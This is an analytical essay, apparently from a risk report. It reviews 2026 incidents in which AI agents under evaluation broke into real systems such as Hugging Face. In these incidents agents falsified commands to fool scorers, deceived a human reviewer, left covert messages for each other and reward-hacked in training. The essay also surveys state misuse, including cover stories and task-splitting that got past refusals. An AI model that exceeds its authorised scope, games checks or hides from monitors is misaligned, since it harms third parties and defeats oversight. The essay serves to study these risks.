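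The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had broken into a real company's systems but carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

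### Beyond the limits of the task

These incidents give the clearest support to the idea that an AI system will pursue a task past the limits people set for it. At Hugging Face, the agents knew where the limits were. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

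Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence, since the instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text and misled it about its surroundings. AISI's cases fall in between. Nobody had told those agents to leave the public alone, and in several runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

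The agents gave some weight to things other than their task. One refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it was malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted the company's machines but held back on ethical grounds, although it kept using its stolen access. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering. A paperclip maximiser would show such scruples only as a tactic. However, METR found that the agents' scruples rarely changed their behaviour.

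OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests that the behaviour came from training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and the probing of off-limits computer systems both became more common over the training runs behind the main model in the attack. As early as May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another when they could not get a file they needed.

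David Thorstad complains that the known failures are mild and often come from very simple systems. The point about simple systems is now out of date, because the models in these incidents were some of the most capable in existence. They committed acts that would be crimes if a person did them, but the damage was nowhere near a catastrophe, so his point about mildness stands.

### Gathering means

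The agents also obtained resources useful for many purposes, including internet access, passwords, administrator rights and each other's labour. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 tried to get money to pay for a phone number. It needed the number to get an email address, and the address to register with the software registry. It failed to raise the money and found a free email provider instead.

Nearly all of this served an immediate task, as the modest form of instrumental convergence predicts. None of these incidents shows the stronger form, in which an agent keeps gathering power until people lose control. The closest case is the Hugging Face attackers, which tended to seek access without a clear plan for using it. The first agent to run code on the company's servers aimed to find something new in other agents' logs and to "help broader ecosystem", apparently meaning the other agents.

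Self-preservation is the first item on Nick Bostrom's list of useful means, but agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or make them fail their tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One agent was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their score, so they were giving up less than it sounds. Even so, they clearly did not put their own survival above everything else.

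If the whole group counts as the agent, its behaviour looks more like self-preservation. A group can sacrifice members and still preserve itself, and this one acted to keep its work going. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated work by hundreds of others. The classic arguments concern a single machine with a single goal, so they offer little guidance on what a thousand copies of two models will do once they make contact.

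### Correction and shutdown

There is considerable evidence that agents will hide misbehaviour, which is one way to resist correction. The Hugging Face attackers often planned ways around automated security checks, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained falsified commands. All the falsifications METR found were small trials within the plan to fool the scorer, and it found little reasoning about how to fool people. OpenAI reached the same view. AISI's worst case is more troubling because the agent focused on deceiving a human reviewer.

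No agent in METR's records warned anybody, though a search found between three and six that considered it. One noticed some exposed passwords and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

METR, AISI and Anthropic describe no agent that resisted being shut down or having its goal changed. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents decided to wait, and another posted on the message board that its password no longer worked. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack. But agents rarely had a chance to see a shutdown coming and act on it. METR thinks some outside process ended most of the attackers without warning, so we can learn very little from their failure to resist.

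OpenAI's first attempt at correction failed because it removed the agents' messages but not the model's habit of leaving them. The company took the software store offline on 5 July, replaced it with a clean copy and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, new agents, rather than the old ones defending their channel, had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI says they came from a model that had been in training while the first message board existed, and it thinks training had rewarded improvised communication.

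### No lasting goal of their own

None of the investigations found an agent that came to the task with its own long-term goal. The Hugging Face attackers were trying to pass their test or help others pass, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to solve the challenge. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". In Google DeepMind's terms, this behaviour is misalignment but not deceptive alignment.

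There is also no sign of Bostrom's treacherous turn in these incidents. The agents openly wrote down their plans to cheat, and OpenAI remarks on how explicit the plans were. A system hiding a long-term plan would presumably be more careful, and investigators who search written reasoning might miss it, but that possibility is not evidence that such a system exists.

The agents in these incidents also lacked a decisive advantage. A volunteer stopped AISI's most persistent agent by reviewing code carefully. The public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Hugging Face expelled the intruders within days, though by then they had administrator-level control of part of its systems.

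METR's findings don't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists them among the questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, and says such an inquiry could take weeks or months. METR also could not run its own experiments on the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away.

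### Engineering failure or misalignment?

Many people read these incidents as failures of engineering and security. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do, with some caution. OpenAI had already said its models acted without malicious intent.

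People made plenty of mistakes in these incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) largely blames gaps in monitoring and governance. AISI had no system for watching its tests as they ran.

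OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is a good reason not to treat the July figures as a forecast of how ordinary products will behave.

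The paperclip argument requires only a system that pursues its task and gives too little weight to everything else, not malice or intent in the human sense. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked people. Every model in AISI's tests had an open internet connection, yet at least 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The numbers are small, and conditions varied between runs, but they suggest that whether an agent goes out of bounds depends on the model as well as on its access to the internet. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

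Anthropic's explanation fits the research model well, since that model stopped once it knew the truth, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says that in the runs where Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. However, Anthropic's detailed account gives that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

The reply about intent weakens the argument for fearing a paperclip maximiser. An agent with no aim beyond its current task has no reason to bide its time, protect its goal through retraining or plan a takeover. The July incidents therefore support the less dramatic argument, that people deploy useful systems whose training has taught them to cut corners. They give much less support to the case for a machine with one permanent goal. An agent that cuts corners can still do enormous damage if people have put it in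 control of something important.

### Are newer models better behaved?

Some evidence suggests that developers can fix these problems. Of the three Claude models that broke into real systems, only the newest stopped on its own. Anthropic finds this cautiously encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. In August 2026, the company also reported a study in which AI systems acting as researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were assigned. It has since rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

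Anthropic produced both the study and the rating, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It has also published embarrassing findings, so its results deserve some trust. The study's more serious limit is that researchers can only target failures they know about. In early July, OpenAI staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood its significance.

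OpenAI has made similar claims for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It says in the model's safety overview that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But later that month the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So progress on this fault has not been steady, although OpenAI found the problem before release and was willing to delay a product over it.

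Astra's chain of thought is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Investigators learned almost everything they know about the agents' motives in July from what the agents wrote to themselves and each other. If that writing becomes less informative, it will be harder to tell a model that has learned to respect its limits from one that has learned not to write down its plans.

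## How states already use AI against others

Nobody had told the agents in those tests to attack real organisations, but in the cases below, people chose the targets and used AI against them. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, and many of the links to governments are uncertain.

### Espionage

The best-known case is a cyber espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for what it says is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the campaign was discovered in mid-September 2025 and targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

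The group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, while a human spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

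Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans still decided which organisations to attack, when to break in and what to take. The operators also had to check Claude's results, which included fabricated findings such as passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a discovery.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruder. It did not explain why it blames the Chinese state, and it supports the 80–90% figure by citing the speed and volume of requests without giving the data. The account is more believable because it includes the embarrassing admission that a cover story fooled Claude, but it also advertises how capable Claude is.

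Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check, because it gives such traces for several cases. In one case, a group used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa, and it spied on hotel guests through hotel wifi. Microsoft also described the hotel method in a July 2026 report.

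This group used AI at every stage. Once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to spend time building another. This group's AI agents monitored whether its malware was being detected and rewrote it until it no longer was. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, is harder to connect to a state. Two members were undergraduates, and one of them was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its AI agents searched for unknown flaws in network equipment and reported more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Thirteen other agents collected public material, some of it about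 the US military.

Anthropic calls the group's hacking espionage and says that what the group collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it names no sponsor. It also says the group concentrated its hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which would be odd for a unit that spies abroad. The evidence fits either state contractors or ambitious students.

БНТ Новини's *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026) summarises a report by the security company ESET on selected state-linked hacking groups between April and September 2026. ESET found that the groups used AI mainly to speed up laborious tasks, such as writing malicious software and building decoy websites.

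Russia is also a target. According to CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026), the Russian security company F6 counted at least nine state-aligned groups that used AI against Russian organisations in 2026, after only isolated cases in 2025. Some of the evidence is thin. In one case F6 inferred the use of AI from a malicious script's format and comments, and in another it found a trace of an AI hacking platform on a server the attackers used. One of the groups has moved towards making money from its victims since 2024, so "state-aligned" may cover some ordinary crime.

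F6 had not seen a fully autonomous attack in real conditions. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported one soon afterwards in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), an automated system analysed a newly released software fix, identified the flaw it repaired and attacked within hours, with no human involved. The system's settings contained notes in Russian and its victims were French websites, but this is not enough to tie it to a government. Google also found a China-linked group building its own automated attack tool for espionage. Three days before Google's report, the FBI warned that criminals had been using one such tool since at least August, against targets that included government and defence organisations.

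### Weapons and targeting

The September report also describes six cases of weapons work. Anthropic could see what the users did with Claude but little of the wider programmes, so the results below are only those it knows about.

| Case | Suspected sponsor | What Claude contributed | Known result | Strength of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket and longer-range missiles (Yemen) | None named | Guidance software and flight simulation | One test firing, apparently a failure | Places the cell in northern Yemen but names no organisation |
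| Anti-torpedo system (China) | A defence manufacturer hoping to supply the Chinese navy | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and some control software | Documents and code | Could not identify the company |
| Radar jamming and attacks on air defences (China) | A defence researcher with links to military research institutions | About 16 software modules | Twelve versions of a planning and simulation program | Rests on account data and the content of the work |
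| Attack-drone swarm (Russia) | Probably freelancers | Code for coordination, target selection and detonation | Tests in simulation, with some code on real circuit boards | Could not verify the team's claim of state funding |
| Purchase of goods with military and civilian uses (Russia) | Government and defence-industry customers | Supplier searches, tender documents and requests that hid the end user | Orders, one of which the buyer described as shipped | Relies partly on the user's own account; some customers unconfirmed |
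| Research on foreign microwave weapons (China) | Party, military or security leaders, as the intended readers | Research in public sources, and briefings | A 23-page report and other briefings | Inferred largely from the professional methods |

The Chinese jamming program ranks an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts in the order to suppress them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and air-defence batteries. The change shows which conflict the researcher had in mind, but it does not show that anyone has decided to attack. Armed forces elsewhere run similar simulations, so this case is better counted as a military use, separate from repression.

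A cell in Yemen divided engineering work among several copies of Claude. One of the cell's missile programmes aimed for a range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but the users hid their purpose and spread the work over many sessions. They fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It does not say who was responsible, but the Houthi movement is the obvious suspect because it controls most of northern Yemen.

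The Russian drone project made less progress, but its design was more alarming. The team wanted drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. It used combat footage from Ukraine to train the target-recognition software.

In all four cases of weapons development, the users already had relevant hardware and expertise, and Claude mainly saved them from hiring programmers. That helps a small cell with few engineers much more than it helps the Chinese defence industry.

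The Iran-linked study of US naval forces was about finding targets rather than building weapons. The user combined public information into a list of American personnel, a guide to tracking ships and aircraft, and a catalogue of known weaknesses in shipboard equipment. Anthropic reports no attack that used the material and names no Iranian agency. A link to the government is likely, though, because the same account was developing software for Iranian state systems, including one for domestic surveillance.

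### Repression

The clearest case of AI doing the work of an engineering team is a surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the operator had this requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic doesn't connect the platform with any particular arrest, but the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented how Malian security services detain and abduct government opponents. The platform runs on local computers with local AI models, so banning the consultant did not stop it.

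Iran's security agencies used Claude to watch people at home and abroad. One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, analysed more than 155,000 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition accounts. Another wrote a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users. Both units fed the same database, where each person's file records their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and has a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but did much of the programming, so its safeguards evidently worked better when the purpose was stated than when the work was broken down into software tasks.

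In China, one operator used Claude to run what looks like an intelligence desk on religious affairs. The operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Taiwanese Christians, and each file listed scandals and other ways to pressure the person. Anthropic says a unit that once had many teams of analysts now has a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic believes the operation was aligned with the government, and one user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

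Anthropic links another group of accounts to a city's cyber police, a police academy and a local state security bureau. A student at the police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on people who might cause unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for "control", with measures that included close monitoring and coercive interviews. The security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic does not know of any harm to the ten citizens or the marchers, so the proven result is a set of documents that officials could act on.

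In the most intrusive Chinese case, a Chinese user who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in and role-played an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. The user looked for targets with money problems or relatives in Xinjiang, the region of China where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security, and it does not report anyone agreeing to inform.

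### Propaganda

Companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. Anthropic found that most of the material in its cases drew little or no genuine response.

Most of the exceptions had support from state media. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian items for a local radio station, which Anthropic rates as Category Four. Anthropic links the user to an influence group that analysts believe Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in 2023. The user also had Claude write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, and had it score employees' articles to help decide whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants. Naming them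 could have led security forces to act against them.

Three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to write manuals, plan campaigns and make official claims look like the work of independent writers. Iranian channels spread some of this material, and Anthropic rates the operation as Category Three. Anthropic also has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign that produced speeches for the UN Human Rights Council in the names of supposedly independent witnesses. Anthropic's summary says this testimony was delivered at a council session, but its detailed account, which is safer to rely on, says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

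OpenAI has reported similar cases. In June 2026 it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. One group wrote social media comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reports that in August the company banned Russian accounts that promoted pro-Russian views, partly through a fake index of national "sovereignty".

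On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* revealed the operation with the greatest reach. People in Russia ran a fake think tank in Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for. They also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a war criminal's ally. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded to a news report about one of the events. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first at that level. OpenAI did not identify who was ultimately in charge.

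AI contributed little to this success. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and generating fake material was a minority of the work. They also asked it to find events they could take credit for. An Iranian operation in the same report relied on AI much more. It used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to real news outlets under seven invented bylines, and the outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI says the activity looked like the work of a company for hire, but it could not identify the company.

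### How much difference AI makes

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. AI might let a thief finish in hours instead of days (speed), or let one analyst replace a team (scale). Anthropic doesn't define depth exactly, but it seems to mean how far an actor can get into a target or a specialist subject. The recruiter in Syria, for example, could use AI to hold conversations in a dialect he didn't speak.

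These are investigators' judgements rather than experimental results, because nobody has watched the same group run the same operation without AI. Anthropic also compares Claude with no AI at all, which makes it easy to show some benefit. To know what Claude added, we would have to compare it with everything else the group could have used, including other AI models. If a police bureau could get almost the same briefings from a freely available model, Claude gave it little uplift, even if AI as a whole gave it a lot.

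*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic measurement. It gives a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The score adds together how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and how large the actual or potential impact is.

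Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so the score is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add theirs to catch cases where one factor is missing. For example, a beginner with no bad intentions might accidentally produce software that breaks into computers and spreads by itself. Multiplication would score this case zero because there is no threatening user, but defenders would still want to know about it. The drawback of adding is that the score can't be used to predict whether an attack will succeed.

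The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Uplift, the model's contribution, is only one part of that score, which can also rise because the users are more dangerous or the potential damage is greater. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also chose accounts they had plenty of detail about, and the 832 accounts include criminals as well as state groups.

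Requests for help developing malware and other attack tools became less common, while requests that imply access to a victim's network became more common. Still, only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move from one machine to another inside a network. The GTG-1002 group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its AI agents carried out one step after another with little help.

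### Are states losing their lead?

Anthropic claims that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state hacking teams and individuals (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Google makes a similar claim (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). If they are right, more of the danger from misuse will come from people who don't work for a state.

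A French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, used it against 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. The Russian espionage group had more than 20 targets, fewer than the activist. But the number of victims is a poor measure of how hard they were to break into. The activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks, while the Russian group's targets included ministries and intelligence bodies.

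Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which supports the idea that skill now matters less. However, the study covers only users Anthropic caught, and the most skilled state hackers are probably better at avoiding detection. If so, the sample would make skill look less important than it is.

The claim that AI lets private people do what states do is much weaker for repression than for hacking. A private person with Claude can't intercept a country's phone calls, summon a neighbour for interrogation or threaten someone's relatives in Xinjiang. AI can replace a government's analysts and programmers, but the government still needs its police and its control of the phone networks to use what the AI produces.

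A narrower gap would also make states harder to identify. Anthropic says that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. Yet in the case of the Chinese research on microwave weapons, it infers "state-grade tradecraft" from the breadth and sophistication of the user's work. If AI lets one person work like a professional intelligence team, that inference needs other evidence, such as the user's own description of the job and the intended readers.

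### What the companies can't see

A company that bans an account usually can't see what the user does next. The Yemeni cell had built a set of simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, and the Chinese jamming researcher was already running a second model on an internal network. Banning users is still worthwhile because it delays them and may reveal their plans, but the company can't tell from a ban whether a programme has ended.

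The September 2026 cases also involved weaker models, namely Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only misuse case involving the more powerful Fable and Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Fable, and one Chinese developer gave up trying to copy its hacking skills. That is encouraging, but it also means we can learn little from these cases about what a state could do with unrestricted access to the strongest models.

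Anthropic has reasons to publish some cases and not others. It competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of copying Claude, and its reports on misuse also advertise its safeguards. This doesn't make the cases false, and different companies' reports agree about AI-assisted hacking and propaganda, which gives some reassurance. But OpenAI and Google have similar interests, and none of the three companies can observe a government that runs a model on its own computers.

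China is particularly well placed to use AI for hacking. Its developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original company's supervision. Dakota Cary, a China consultant at the security company SentinelOne, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* that such models are running "well beyond anyone's oversight". China has also spent a decade improving its system for training hackers.

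Anthropic says it saw some of this normally hidden use only because two Chinese developers secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police thought they were using DeepSeek, as did someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Another user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model when they asked whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally.

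## Whether state misuse could cause a catastrophe

None of the state operations that AI companies have exposed came close to killing a million people. But the companies may never see the weapons an army prepares for a future war, so these cases are a poor guide to the worst that could happen. State misuse of AI could in principle lead to catastrophe in four ways, through an attack on power and water systems, a biological weapon, a nuclear war, or a dictatorship that AI makes permanent.

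### Attacks on infrastructure

The most detailed scenario is in Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which describes fully autonomous AI agents that plan and carry out hacking operations for a state. A government might build one because threatening to cut off a country's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful means of coercion. It might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect an arms race in which states field such agents before fully testing them.

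The catastrophe comes when the owner loses control of the agent, which might escape during development or spread too far in a deliberate attack. A rogue drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself. Once the agent had spread copies and fragments across networks worldwide, defenders would have to find every one. Because deliberate misuse has then become loss of control, the scenario belongs partly to each of the two risks under comparison.

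In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. Dubber and Lazar thought specialised AI tools could already handle every stage of an attack with little or no help, except the last, in which the agent decides what to do with its access. Another obstacle is that a large model runs slowly when split across distant machines with unreliable connections. They thought both were engineering problems that a well-funded state could probably solve within a few years. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was a step towards such an agent, but people still chose its targets and decided when to break in.

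Dubber and Lazar argue that such an agent need not break down when it meets something unfamiliar, because data travels in standard formats, which makes computer networks easier to interpret than the physical world. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, although neither could adapt to what it found. The copying might not give the agent away either, since thieves have often taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies that failed to notice in time.

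WannaCry and NotPetya are also a reason for doubt, since damage on that scale did not cause mass death. To kill a million people, an attack would probably have to cut off power or water across a large area for a long time, despite repair crews' efforts. Dubber and Lazar neither explain how an attack could lead to mass death nor estimate how many people would die. Their threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than a million deaths, because the scale they borrow places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom. They recommend separate networks, manual controls and paper records, which would make a long outage less likely, but they say operators often lack these protections because of the cost.

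Britain's AISI has measured how well models can carry out long cyberattacks by themselves. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so it is more like a power station or waterworks than The Last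 Ones is.

Both simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. The model starts with access to a small network with no staff or software defending it, and it isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking skills, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra scored 100% on short tests of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It barely improved at evading detection, a skill that AISI's simulations leave out, scoring 52% against Sol's 51%.

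A government may not need the best American models. On The Last Ones, a cyber test, open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

The main restraints on using such a weapon are the fear of retaliation and the risk that it will spread to the attacker's own networks. Neither does much to discourage a government from building one, since it can threaten its rivals with an agent it never releases.

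### Biological weapons

A contagious disease could kill a million people much more easily than a power cut could, since a million is only about one in 8,000 of the people alive. The best public experiment on whether AI helps people do the laboratory work is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

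Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and other results suggest that there was one. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the data after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit than against a modest one. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

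We can't tell from these results whether AI would help a state a lot or hardly at all, because a government with a weapons programme would employ experts. Experts would gain less than novices from basic instruction, but they might gain more from suggestions about design. The models in the trial often recommended the wrong materials, and the novices struggled to get accurate answers. An expert would be better at asking questions and spotting mistakes. The models have also improved since 2025.

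Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* ranks biological weapons with cyberattacks as the most worrying AI-enhanced weapons in the near term, because AI can contribute through software alone, the potential damage is high, and more people could acquire the weapons. The last reason applies less to states, many of which could already hire the necessary scientists. But AI might let a government work faster or with a smaller team, which would be easier to keep secret. The government would still have to produce and test the weapon in the physical world.

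A government also has a strong reason not to release a contagious disease, because its own people could catch it. To protect them, it would need a vaccine or treatment and a way to distribute it without revealing the plan. That reason is weaker for a regime that is about to fall or cares little about its population, and it does not prevent laboratory accidents.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks private misuse and accidents are a greater danger than misuse by states. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he predicts that AGI would spread the ability to make weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups, including some with unclear links to states. He also expects more laboratory accidents. If Fearon is right, most of the added biological risk will come from these two sources, though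 a government that arms a proxy group would still share the blame.

### Nuclear war

A large nuclear war would kill far more than a million people, so the question is whether AI makes one more likely. Researchers at King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) replies that no government is likely to give a model that choice. An enemy could manipulate the data the model receives, and there has never been a nuclear war for it to learn from. American law calls for a human to take part in nuclear decisions, and in 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Above all, political leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives.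 A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, although a secret project might not appear in published requests.

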